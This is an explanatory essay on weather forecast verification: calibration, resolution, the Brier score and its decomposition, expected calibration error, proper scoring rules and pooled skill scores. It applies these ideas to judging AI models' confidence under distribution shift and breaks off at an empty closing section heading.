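# What weather forecast verification teaches about AI confidence under distribution shift

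## Weather probabilities, AI confidence and changing conditions

Forecast verification judges the quality of forecasts by comparing them with what happened. Meteorologists have used it for decades to check probabilities, such as a 30% chance of rain. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce probabilities too. A language model, which writes text by predicting it piece by piece, can answer a legal question and give a 90% chance that its answer is right. Its developer can test such estimates on questions with known answers. Suppose nine in ten of the answers given at 90% are right. What does this show about the system's answers to other people's questions a year later?

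It shows that the 90% figure was accurate for the test questions. The figure may not fit other questions if they differ from the test in ways that affect how often the system is right. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on. Weather forecasters face such shifts all the time, since no winter repeats the last one. Calibration, which meteorologists usually call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Forecasters' calibration has a long public record, which can teach us about AI confidence if we look closely at what the forecasters checked.

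### What a chance of rain means

In US National Weather Service forecasts, "a 30% chance of rain" means a 30% probability that at least 0.01 inch of precipitation (melted, if it comes as snow) will fall at a specific measuring point during the forecast period. The Cornell meteorologist Daniel Wilks gives this definition in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. The forecaster usually assumes that the probability is the same throughout a city, and the service then checks the forecast only at the official rain gauge. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, who produced much of the early evidence on forecasters' probabilities, explained this practice in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (1973).

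Many people interpret the number differently, some as the chance of rain somewhere in the city and others as the share of the city that will get wet. The chance of rain somewhere in the city can be much higher than the chance at the gauge. In 1966 the meteorologist Edward Epstein worked out the relation between the two for idealised circular patches of rain scattered at random. If each patch is as big as the city, a 10% chance at the gauge corresponds to a 34% chance of rain somewhere in the city. If each patch covers a hundred times the city's area, the chance of rain somewhere in the city drops to 12%.

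Forecasters also mixed up the definitions. Murphy and Winkler had questioned almost 700 of them and found that many used their own. In the winter of 1972–73 they asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for the probability of rain at each of five gauges and the probability of rain anywhere in the area. The chance for the whole area can never be lower than the chance at any gauge inside it, so the forecasters were incoherent in the 59 of 770 cases where they put it lower. In another 685 they gave the area the same number as the gauge they rated most likely to get rain. These equal numbers weren't necessarily mistakes, because winter rain tends to come in broad systems and the forecasters had to round most probabilities to the nearest ten percentage points.

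The same problem arises when checking an AI system. A 90% chance of being "right" means little until someone has specified who grades the answer, which answer key they use, and how they score a partly correct answer.

### How a weather service checks its probabilities

Wilks traces the first recognisably modern numerical rain probabilities to a 1920 paper by Hallenbeck. In the mid-1950s the US Weather Bureau and a private firm, the Travelers Weather Service, began issuing them on trial at selected places. The Bureau, soon to become the National Weather Service, extended them to the whole country in 1965. Forecasters and the public resisted at first, then came to regard the numbers as a normal part of the forecast. The national programme also left meteorology with very large sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail, which no other field had, according to the review *Probability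 Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984).

Evaluation requires many forecasts because one forecast provides very little evidence of accuracy. In *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program* (1986), Weather Service meteorologists Sangster and Manker remarked that a 40% forecast is both right and wrong whether or not it rains. The evaluator therefore gathers all the occasions on which the forecast was 40%, counts how often it rained, and does the same for every other probability used.

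Sangster and Manker applied the procedure to automated forecasts for the coming night, which statistical formulas had derived from a computer model of the atmosphere. Their data covered 62 days from the cool season of 1985–86 at 30 stations in the central United States. When the automated forecast was 10%, it rained 65 times out of 565, or 11.5%. When it was 30%, it rained 99 times out of 273, or 36.3%. Chance could easily produce the small discrepancy at 10%. The discrepancy at 30% is a little over twice the standard error for independent cases, but stations that share a storm aren't independent, so it is weak evidence of a fault. Sangster and Manker also compared these forecasts with Sangster's own, using the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome.

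How much trust should a run of such checks create? Epstein gave a formula for this too, which Wilks reproduces. Suppose a user's initial faith in a forecast of probability ρ is worth L past cases. The user then sees n forecasts at ρ, and rain follows r of them. The user's new estimate of the true frequency is

(Lρ + r) / (L + n).

In 1966 Epstein chose a cautious L of 10, meaning that a forecast of 50% might correspond to a real frequency anywhere from 20% to 80%. If it then rained after five of ten such forecasts, the estimate would stay at 50% and its standard deviation would shrink from about 15 percentage points to 11. With thousands of cases, the initial faith no longer matters. Half a year of forecasts across the country in 1980 gave a sample of about 12,000 and left a standard deviation of around 2.5 points. Wilks concludes that users can take such probabilities at face value.

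The formula assumes that the next forecast comes from the same process as the checked ones, and the answer to the opening question depends on that assumption. More cases reduce the uncertainty about that process, but not about a different one. Twelve thousand test questions in English provide very little evidence about how an AI will do on questions in Amharic, however small the error bar.

Weather services deal with changing conditions by checking their forecasts continuously, which they can do because the outcome of tonight's forecast is known tomorrow. The *National Weather Service public forecast verification summary, April 1973 to March 1978* (1981) reports that forecasts improved gradually over the period, but the percentage of correct precipitation forecasts rose sharply in 1976 and fell back to its 1975 level in 1977. Percent correct is a cruder measure than calibration, but a service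 that had tested its forecasts only in 1976 and published the result would have led users to expect too much accuracy the following year. A developer who tests an AI system only before release also risks overstating how well it will perform later.

### The Denver temperature experiment

Rain at a gauge is a yes-or-no event, so a single probability is enough to forecast it. Temperature needs a range, and in the early 1970s the Weather Service gave its temperature forecasts without probabilities. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reported an experiment on whether forecasters could supply them. Between August 1972 and March 1973, four forecasters at the Denver office predicted high and low temperatures whenever they were on public forecasting duty. They had an average of 26 years' experience, including 17.5 in Denver, according to the fuller account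 in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974).

Two of the four forecasters built their ranges by repeated halving. Each first named a temperature that the actual temperature was equally likely to be above or below. He then split the range below it into two equally likely parts, split the lowest part again, and did the same in the other direction above it. These five judgments gave one range that should contain the actual temperature half the time and a wider one that should contain it three-quarters of the time. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained it 60 times (45%) and the 75% ranges contained it 97 times (73%). Both results are within ordinary sampling error of the stated probabilities.

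The ranges were also informative. A forecaster could be well calibrated just by quoting the historical spread of temperatures for the month, but that spread is wide. The Denver ranges were 6.2°F and 11.7°F wide on average, much narrower than ranges based on past climate. Across all four forecasters, the midpoints missed the actual temperature by an average of 3.8°F, compared with about 9°F for the month's typical value.

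The other two forecasters were instead given ranges of fixed width, 5°F and 9°F, centred on their own best estimate, and had to say how likely the temperature was to fall within each. Over 122 forecasts, they gave the narrow range an average probability of 60%, and it contained the temperature 46% of the time. For the wide range, the figures were 80% and 66%. These gaps are about three times what chance would explain. So forecasters with the same training, in the same office and climate, were well calibrated when asked one way and clearly overconfident when asked the other.

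With only two forecasters using each question format, the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from differences between the forecasters. One of the two fixed-width forecasters also made central estimates that were 1.5°F too low on average, and a range around a misplaced centre will miss more often, whatever probability goes with it.

Murphy and Winkler (1975), in *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, repeated the test in Milwaukee, partly to see how it would go in a different climate. Five forecasters took part from October 1974 to July 1975, with written instructions only. For the three who used repeated halving, the 50% ranges contained the temperature 54% of the time and the 75% ranges 79%, so this time the ranges were, if anything, slightly too wide. This is good evidence that the Denver result was not due to chance. It is weaker evidence about distribution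 shift, because the Milwaukee forecasters were forecasting for a climate they knew, and the study did not test forecasters who had just moved to a new one.

In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) drew on both the operational programme and the experiments, and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for precipitation and for high and low temperatures. By then, the rain forecasters had practised for more than a decade with daily feedback on their forecasts. Few experts in other fields get such regular feedback, and an AI system in use often gets none.

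### Where an AI system's confidence comes from

A human forecaster's probability is a judgment. For a language model, "confidence" can mean several different quantities, and they needn't agree with one another.

The most direct measure of a language model's confidence is the token probability. The model writes in tokens, usually words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. An answer of ten tokens at 95% each gets only about 60%, even if it is certainly true, and if there are five ways to phrase a correct answer, the model splits its probability among them. Like the St. Louis forecasters' area figures, the number may be the probability of a different event from the one the user has in mind. The mismatch is smallest in multiple-choice tests, where the whole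 answer is a single letter.

A developer can instead have the model write a percentage, or a phrase such as "very likely", next to its answer. A stated percentage refers to the chance that the answer is correct, and anyone can read it. But the model generates the percentage like the rest of the text, so nothing guarantees that it tracks the token probabilities. A phrase must also be converted into a number before anyone can check it.

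A developer can estimate a model's confidence from how often its answers agree, without asking the model to rate its own confidence. The developer puts the same question to the model 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers by meaning. If 18 of them match, the confidence is 90%. This method detects uncertainty when the answers vary, but it fails when the model has learned a common error and repeats it all 20 times.

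The last method is to train a separate predictor of correctness. The developer collects many questions, marks the model's answers right or wrong, and fits a second, usually smaller, program to predict the mark from the question, the answer or the model's internal activity. The nearest weather equivalent is the automated rain forecast, which also uses a formula fitted to past outcomes. The predictor can be well calibrated on cases like those it was trained on, and its dependence on its training data is more obvious than that of the other methods.

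The Denver result is a warning against assuming that calibration carries over from one measure of a model's confidence to another. Even if a model's stated percentages are calibrated, its token probabilities need a separate check, and so do percentages that a developer obtains with a differently worded request.

### Three ways for conditions to change

Statisticians classify distribution shift by what changes and what stays the same. Each kind makes confidence estimates unreliable in a different way.

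In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. A summer may bring more days of scattered showers and fewer broad fronts than usual, although each type of day produces rain as often as it always did. Suppose an AI system gives 90% confidence to its answers on both general-knowledge and legal questions, but gets 95% of the general-knowledge questions right and 75% of the legal ones. On a test with three general-knowledge questions for every legal one, it gets 90% right, so its confidence looks perfectly calibrated. At a law firm where those proportions are reversed, it gets 80% right, even though its accuracy on each type of question is the same as in the test.

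Label shift is a change in the base rate, the long-run frequency of an event, while the event looks the same when it occurs. The base rate had changed by the time of the Denver experiment. Murphy and Winkler had computed typical temperatures for each month from the five preceding years, and actual temperatures should exceed the typical value about half the time. During the experiment, the night-time lows exceeded it on 75% of occasions. The forecasters, who could see the current weather, did much better, but their estimates were still too low on 57% of occasions. Murphy and Winkler suspected that the nights were unusually warm and that the forecasters hadn't corrected for it.

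An AI detector can greatly overstate the probability of an event that is rarer in use than it was in training. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an event given the evidence equal its prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose a developer trains a fraud detector on messages of which half are fraudulent, and it gives a certain message a 90% chance of fraud, or odds of 9 to 1. Because the prior odds were even, the evidence has a strength of 9. In a real inbox where one message in a hundred is fraudulent, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the same evidence yields odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. If the detector still reports 90%, it overstates the probability by a factor of about eleven, even though it can distinguish fraudulent messages from legitimate ones as well as it did in training.

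Concept shift changes the relationship between input and outcome. A weather service may replace its computer model with one that computes lower humidity under the same conditions. A computed humidity that used to precede rain four times in ten might now precede it six times in ten, and a formula fitted to the old model will give probabilities that are too low. For a language model, the simplest case is a question whose answer has changed. For example, parliament amends a tax rule in March, a user asks about it in April in the same words as earlier users, and the model gives the outdated answer as confidently as before.

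A developer can often detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, for example by noticing a rise in legal questions. Concept shift may not change the inputs at all. The April question about tax is identical to the one from February, and only someone who knows the new rule can tell that the answer is wrong.

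## Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

To tell whether an AI system's confidence has got worse under new conditions, a developer needs a measure of how good it was before. Meteorologists use several measures, because probabilities can be good in one respect and useless in another. Suppose it rains on 45% of days in a city, and a forecaster there gives a 45% chance of rain every morning. Over the years the forecasts match how often it rains, but they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

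That forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because calibration only has to hold for the probabilities a forecaster uses, and he uses just one. His forecasts lack resolution, which is how much the observed frequencies differ between cases given different probabilities. Resolution depends on how the forecasts sort the cases, not on which probability each group is given. If it rains on 90% of the days with a 10% forecast and on 10% of the days with a 90% forecast, the calibration is terrible but the resolution is high. A user who notices the pattern can swap the numbers and have excellent forecasts. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes in its guide to verification methods that forecasts can be wrong and still have resolution, provided they separate one type of outcome from another.

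Sharpness is the tendency to give probabilities near 0 or 1 or, for a temperature forecast, narrow ranges. It depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can measure it before the outcomes are known. An AI system that gives every answer 99% confidence is very sharp, but it has no resolution because its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

Calibration is easier to repair than resolution. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration. If events follow 80% forecasts only 70% of the time, the forecaster can issue 70% instead, as long as the old record still applies. This relabelling can't improve resolution. If a model gives 80% confidence to its sound and unsound legal answers alike, a lawyer still won't know which ones to check after the 80% is changed to another number.

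### Reading a reliability diagram

To draw a reliability diagram, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities, such as 5–15% and 15–25%, then plots each group as a point, with forecast probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than forecast, which for an AI system's answers is overconfidence. A point above it means the reverse. The automated rain forecasts that Sangster and Manker checked would give two points above the diagonal, slightly at 10% and clearly at 30%. If the points form a flat line, the event was equally common whatever the forecast, so the forecasts had no resolution.

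The evaluator should also show how many forecasts lie behind each point on the diagram, either as a number beside it or in a small histogram underneath, because the point's position doesn't show this. Suppose events followed 80% forecasts 70% of the time. With ten forecasts, this is weak evidence of a fault, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see seven or fewer events about one time in three. With a hundred forecasts, such a forecaster would see 70 or fewer only about one time in a hundred.

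The histogram also shows sharpness, and it can reveal how little of an AI system's diagram is well supported. If a model gives more than 90% confidence to 900 answers on a thousand-question test, the other nine groups share only 100 answers, an average of about eleven each. These counts can still overstate the evidence, because questions drawn from the same document, like rain gauges under the same storm, are not independent.

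### The Brier score and its three parts

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950. For N forecasts, with p the probability and y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)².

An 80% forecast therefore scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. For an AI system's confidence, the event is that its answer is right.

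In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Suppose the forecasts fall into groups that each share one probability. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in group k, pₖ their probability, fₖ the frequency of the event in that group, and b the base rate across all N cases. Then

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²

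uncertainty = b(1 − b).

The reliability term is the average squared vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with larger groups counting for more. Despite its name, it is best at zero. The resolution term measures how far the groups' frequencies lie from the base rate. It is subtracted, so forecasts that separate likely cases from unlikely ones get a lower, better score. The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes, peaking at 0.25 when the event happens half the time and falling to zero when it always or never happens.

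Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance on 100 occasions and it happens 70 times, then gives it a 20% chance on another 100 occasions and it happens 20 times. The base rate is 90 in 200, or 0.45. The 80% forecasts are 0.1 above the observed frequency and the 20% forecasts match it, so reliability is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. The observed frequencies, 0.7 and 0.2, are each 0.25 from the base rate, so resolution is 0.25² = 0.0625. Uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The Brier score is 0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.19.

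Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers an easier way to understand the terms, as differences between scores. Replacing each forecast with the frequency that followed it changes 80% to 70% and leaves 20% the same. This lowers the Brier score by 0.005, to 0.185, and that reduction is the reliability term. Replacing every forecast with the base rate gives a score of 0.2475, which is 0.0625 higher than 0.185, and that difference is the resolution term. Reliability is thus the amount by which recalibration could have lowered the score, and resolution is the improvement of the recalibrated forecasts over always forecasting the base rate.

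| Forecasts issued | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 70% and 20% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.185 | 0 |
| Always 45% | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0 |

The 0.185 is too optimistic because it comes from fitting and scoring the correction on the same outcomes. If every forecast were a unique number, such as 81.3%, and so had its own group, the recalibrated forecasts would all be 0 or 1 and all be right, and the calculated resolution would be as high as possible. Larger groups reduce this bias but don't remove it. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* explains that a decomposition based on a finite archive overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. A developer can avoid the problem by fitting the correction on one set of questions and scoring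 it on another.

The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores from different tests. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good score without skill. This is one reason meteorologists also report skill scores, which compare a forecast with a reference forecast. Unlike a rain forecaster, who has no influence on the rain, an AI model produces the answers whose correctness it rates. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer 95% confidence scores 0.0475, much better than the 0.19 above, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets every question wrong and gives every answer 0% confidence scores a perfect 0. A Brier score for AI confidence therefore means little unless the developer also reports the system's accuracy.

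### What expected calibration error misses

AI papers commonly summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher groups the answers by confidence, often into ten groups of equal width, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |pₖ − fₖ|,

where pₖ is now the average confidence in the group. In the worked example, half of the forecasts have a gap of 0.1 and half have none, so ECE is 0.05.

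ECE is calculated from the same quantities as the reliability term and has no counterpart to resolution. The forecaster who always gives 45% has a perfect ECE and ranks above the one who gives 80% and 20%, despite having a far worse Brier score. A developer could exploit this by showing a model's overall test accuracy next to every answer instead of the model's own confidence. ECE on that test would fall to zero, but users would lose any indication of which answers to doubt.

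ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Merging the two groups in the worked example leaves ECE at 0.05, but merging can easily hide a large fault. Suppose a model gives 82% confidence to 100 answers, of which 92 are right, and 88% to another 100, of which 78 are right. With ten groups, all 200 answers fall between 80% and 90%. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is zero. With twenty groups, the two sets are separated, each with a gap of ten points, and ECE is 0.10. The model's confidence was misleading, since the answers it rated higher were less often right. The Brier score needs no groups and shows the problem. It is 0.133 for the model, worse than the 0.128 it would get by giving every answer 85% confidence.

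Very small groups create the opposite problem, because chance alone produces gaps. If a perfectly calibrated system gives a group of answers 70% confidence, the gap will average about one percentage point when the group has a thousand answers and about eleven when it has ten. These gaps don't cancel out, because ECE counts gaps in either direction as errors. ECE values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used similar groupings and similar numbers of questions.

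Researchers sometimes supplement ECE with the area under the relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which measures what ECE leaves out. For AI confidence, the area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It doesn't measure calibration. In the worked example, the area is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the constant forecaster. If the forecaster in the example changed every 80% to 99%, the area would stay at 0.75, but the Brier score would rise from 0.19 to 0.227.

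### Why proper scores discourage misreporting

A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the probability he actually believes. The Brier score has this property, and the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, his expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The reported probability affects only the first part, which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.22 for 80% and 0.30 for 100%.

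Squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome is essential because a penalty based on the absolute difference would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. ECE equals the average absolute difference when every group contains a single answer.

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen's *Verification* (2017) explains that proper scores encourage honesty, because a forecaster can't expect to improve the score by deliberately departing from the true distribution. Bröcker and Smith's *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (2006) defends proper scores without relying on anyone's motives, arguing that only these scores evaluate probabilities consistently. That argument applies to software too. Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a model that are each right 70% of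 the time. One attaches 70% to its answers and the other 100%. If the score is the average absolute difference between probability and outcome, the second version wins, so the developer would release the overconfident one even though nobody had tried to cheat.

Proper scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. A wrong answer at 99% confidence scores 4.6 and one at 99.99% scores 9.2, whereas their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1. Because the Brier score barely distinguishes a one-in-a-hundred chance of error from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, rare events need separate tests.

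Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score best when they report the probabilities they believe. But in a contest that rewards only first place, a forecaster may have a better chance of winning by exaggerating those probabilities and hoping to be lucky. An AI leaderboard can tempt developers to do the same.

### Seidenfeld's objection and the principle of sharpness

Philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) argues against rewarding forecasters for calibration alone. Over a short run, a calibration score is improper because it gives forecasters a reason to ignore what they know about the case at hand and report the more predictable frequency of a larger class.

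A small calculation supports his claim. Suppose a forecaster's evidence gives a 70% chance of rain on five days and 20% on five others, and his penalty is the reliability term. If the forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, each group has only five days, so its rain frequency will probably differ noticeably from the forecast by chance. His expected penalty is 0.037. If he instead forecasts 45% every day, all ten days form one group, chance variation averages out more, and his expected penalty falls by half to 0.0185, even though he has withheld what he knows. The Brier score favors the honest forecasts, with an expected penalty of 0.185, compared with 0.2475 for the constant forecast.

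He can also repair a bad record. Suppose it rained on only 70 of the 100 days for which he forecast an 80% chance of rain. He then waits for 50 days on which rain is certain and forecasts 80% for those too. His record is now 120 rainy days out of 150, exactly 80%, although he knew the last 50 forecasts were wrong.

Seidenfeld argues that calibration is an inadequate standard even over a longer run. He could draw on a theorem that the statistician Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. It shows that a coherent Bayesian, meaning a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who updates them as outcomes arrive, is practically certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Two such forecasters may disagree about every storm and still each have this certainty, so it gives no reason to prefer either. This second argument is a weaker guide to practice because it concerns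 what forecasters expect of themselves, and an outside evaluator with a few thousand outcomes can still discover that one of them was wrong.

The best answer to the objection is that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed this principle in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* while working on a different problem, forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as wind speed. Under the principle, forecasters must be calibrated, and those who are compete on how much they narrow down the outcome.

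They illustrated the need for this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. In each round, the computer drew a "current state of the atmosphere" at random, then drew an outcome from a distribution centered on it. The ideal forecaster knew the state and issued that distribution. The climatological forecaster ignored the state and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes. An "unfocused" forecaster blended the correct distribution with one shifted up or down at random. The fourth forecaster, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, handed each forecast to one of three students, each with a different fault.

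| Forecaster | Outcomes inside 50% range | Outcomes inside 90% range | Average width of 90% range | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

The calibration columns barely distinguish the ideal forecaster from the others, but the widths do, and so does the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score that adds up the Brier scores for every threshold the outcome might exceed. The forecaster who always gives 45% has the same weakness as the climatological one. He is calibrated, but less sharp than any calibrated forecaster who can separate wet days from dry ones. For yes-or-no events, preferring the sharper of two calibrated forecasters agrees exactly with the Brier score. When calibration is perfect, resolution equals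 the variance of the issued probabilities, so spreading them further apart while staying calibrated lowers the score.

Gneiting and colleagues call the principle a conjecture and show that a forecaster can pass a weak calibration check with sharper forecasts than the ideal forecaster's. To put numbers on their construction, suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 on hard days and 0.25 on easy ones. A forecaster who issues distributions with standard deviations of about 0.79 and 0.40 can pass the check over both kinds of day together, with a lower average variance than the ideal forecaster. This forecaster is overconfident on hard days and underconfident on easy ones, and the two errors cancel out in the check. The principle also doesn't entirely remove Seidenfeld's incentive, since a forecaster who must first pass a calibration test over a short run may still hedge to pass it. Gneiting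 and colleagues therefore rank forecasters using proper scores, which reward calibration and sharpness together.

### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

Even a proper score covers only part of what people want from a forecast. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happened, which all the measures above assess. Value is the benefit people gain by using the forecasts in their decisions.

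Seidenfeld's objection is about consistency, and Murphy showed by example that losing consistency directly affects both quality and value. Of the three, consistency is the hardest to apply to AI. A meteorologist can know that he believes 70% but reported 80%. For a language model, an evaluator can compare the stated percentage with the token probabilities or with how often repeated answers agree, but there is no settled reason to treat any of these as the model's real judgment.

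The concept of value applies easily to AI, because value depends on the user. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but hardly any value. Quality and value can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the worked example describes a model's answers: 100 at 80% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 20%, of which 20 are right. Checking an answer costs the user 1 unit and always catches an error. If relying on a wrong answer costs 2 units, the user should check whenever confidence is below 50%. The user then trusts the first hundred answers, which costs 60 units in errors, and checks the rest, which costs 100, for a total of 160. If the model gave every answer 45% confidence, the user would check them all, at a cost of 200.

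For a second user, a wrong answer costs 4, so he should check whenever confidence is below 75%. He trusts the answers marked 80%, but only 70% of them are right. His errors cost 120 and his checks cost 100, for a total of 220. With the constant 45%, he would have checked everything for 200, even though its Brier score is much worse. Correcting the 80% to 70% would also reduce his cost to 200, and it would leave the first user's at 160.

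## Why pooled scores hide failures in particular conditions

A Brier score depends partly on how hard the events were to predict, so meteorologists also report a skill score, the proportional improvement of a forecast's score over that of a reference forecast. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists the usual references as random chance, persistence (assuming that the weather stays as it last was) and climatology, meaning the base rate. With the base rate as reference,

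Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts) / (Brier score of always forecasting the base rate).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who does no better than the base rate has a skill of 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. The forecaster who gave 80% and 20% in the worked example has a skill of 1 − 0.19/0.2475, or about 0.23. The AI model that was right 95% of the time and always gave 95% confidence has a skill of 0, because its Brier score of 0.0475 is the same as the reference's.

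A skill score depends on which base rate the reference forecast uses. To get enough cases, evaluators often pool forecasts from many places and seasons and use one base rate for all of them. This can make forecasts appear skillful when they are not.

### The two-island experiment

In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet covered by ocean except for two small islands, where predicting the weather is impossible. Forecasters can know only the long-run distribution of temperatures on each island.

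Hamill and Juras simulated daily maximum temperatures on two islands. They drew each temperature at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +α for one island and −α for the other, and simulated 40,000 days for each island and each value of α. Each forecast was an ensemble, a set of forecasts of the same event whose spread expresses uncertainty. They drew its 100 members from the same curve as the temperature but independently of it, so the members held no information about that particular day. The event was a temperature above zero, and its forecast probability was the share of members above zero.

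The skill should be zero throughout, but the Brier skill score for both islands together rose steadily as α increased and the two climates moved apart. At α = 1, the temperature exceeds zero with probability 0.84 on the warm island and 0.16 on the cold one. The scores below use the unrounded values, 0.841 and 0.159, and assume the ensemble is large enough to give those probabilities exactly.

| Days scored | Forecast | Base rate | Brier score | Reference score | Skill |
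|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm island | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0 |
| Cold island | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0 |
| Both islands | 0.84 or 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.133 | 0.250 | 0.47 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, and only the reference changes, from each island's own base rate to 50%, which matches neither island. Pooling also inflates the area under the ROC curve. It is 0.5 on each island, which is chance level, but 0.84 for the two together, because most of the warm days come from the island with the higher forecasts.

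In the slides for a talk on the paper, Hamill and Juras respond to the objection that the pooled score is correct and just uses a different climatology. They accept that anyone may calculate it this way, but say people will draw wrong conclusions from it because the island is a hidden variable that should have been a predictor. Pooling also makes real improvements harder to see, because good and mediocre forecasts all score close to 1 when α is very large.

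Their answer is convincing for the islanders, who know where they live. A traveller who didn't know which island the forecast was for would learn something from a forecast of 84% rather than 16%. Users of AI systems are often in the traveller's position, since they can't tell which questions are hard for the system. A pooled score can therefore measure something useful to them, as long as nobody takes it as a measure of how well the system judges individual answers.

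Pooling also gives places unequal weight. In an example from the slides, the forecast gives two locations a 5% chance of heavy rain each, and both stay dry. The base rate is 5% at location A, so the skill there is 0. At location B it is 25%, so the skill is 0.96. The pooled score is 0.92, well above the two locations' average of 0.48, because the reference forecast's squared error is 25 times larger at B than at A and B dominates the sum.

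### Remedies, and a case with real rain

Hamill and Juras's main remedy is to score each group of cases with similar base rates separately. An evaluator who needs a single number can then average the groups' skill scores, weighted by the number of cases, which gives zero for the islands and 0.48 for locations A and B. The evaluator could instead keep one pooled calculation but use each case's local base rate in the reference. That also gives zero for the islands, but it doesn't fix the unequal weighting, since the 0.92 for A and B already uses local base rates.

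An evaluator can also redefine the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere. "Warmer than this island's median" has a base rate of 50% on every island, so pooling does no harm. But the new event may not be the one the user cares about, since a farmer worries about frost, not the local median. This method has no obvious AI equivalent, because users want to know whether an answer is right, not whether it is better than usual for that type of question.

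Hamill and Juras advise evaluators to publish exactly how they calculated a score and to test the score on forecasts that consist only of local base rates, which should show no skill.

The effect is large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras took forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States, for every January and February from 1979 to 2003, on a grid with points about 32 km apart. They scored these yes-or-no forecasts with the equitable threat score, which is the share of hits among all occasions when the event was forecast or happened, after removing the hits expected by chance. With all the grid points pooled, the score was about 0.415. When they sorted the points into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group and took the weighted average, it was about 0.28. The forecasts had skill, but the pooled score was higher than the score at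 most of the grid points. Scores were best in the south-east and on the west coast, where heavy rain is common, and those places supplied most of the hits.

Separate scoring needs long records, and 25 winters was long enough. With a short record, the evaluator can estimate each local base rate only roughly. If the evaluator also estimates it from the same outcomes used to score the forecasts, the reference forecast based on it fits those outcomes too well, which makes the forecasts being scored look less skilful than they are.

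### AI weather models by country, income and land cover

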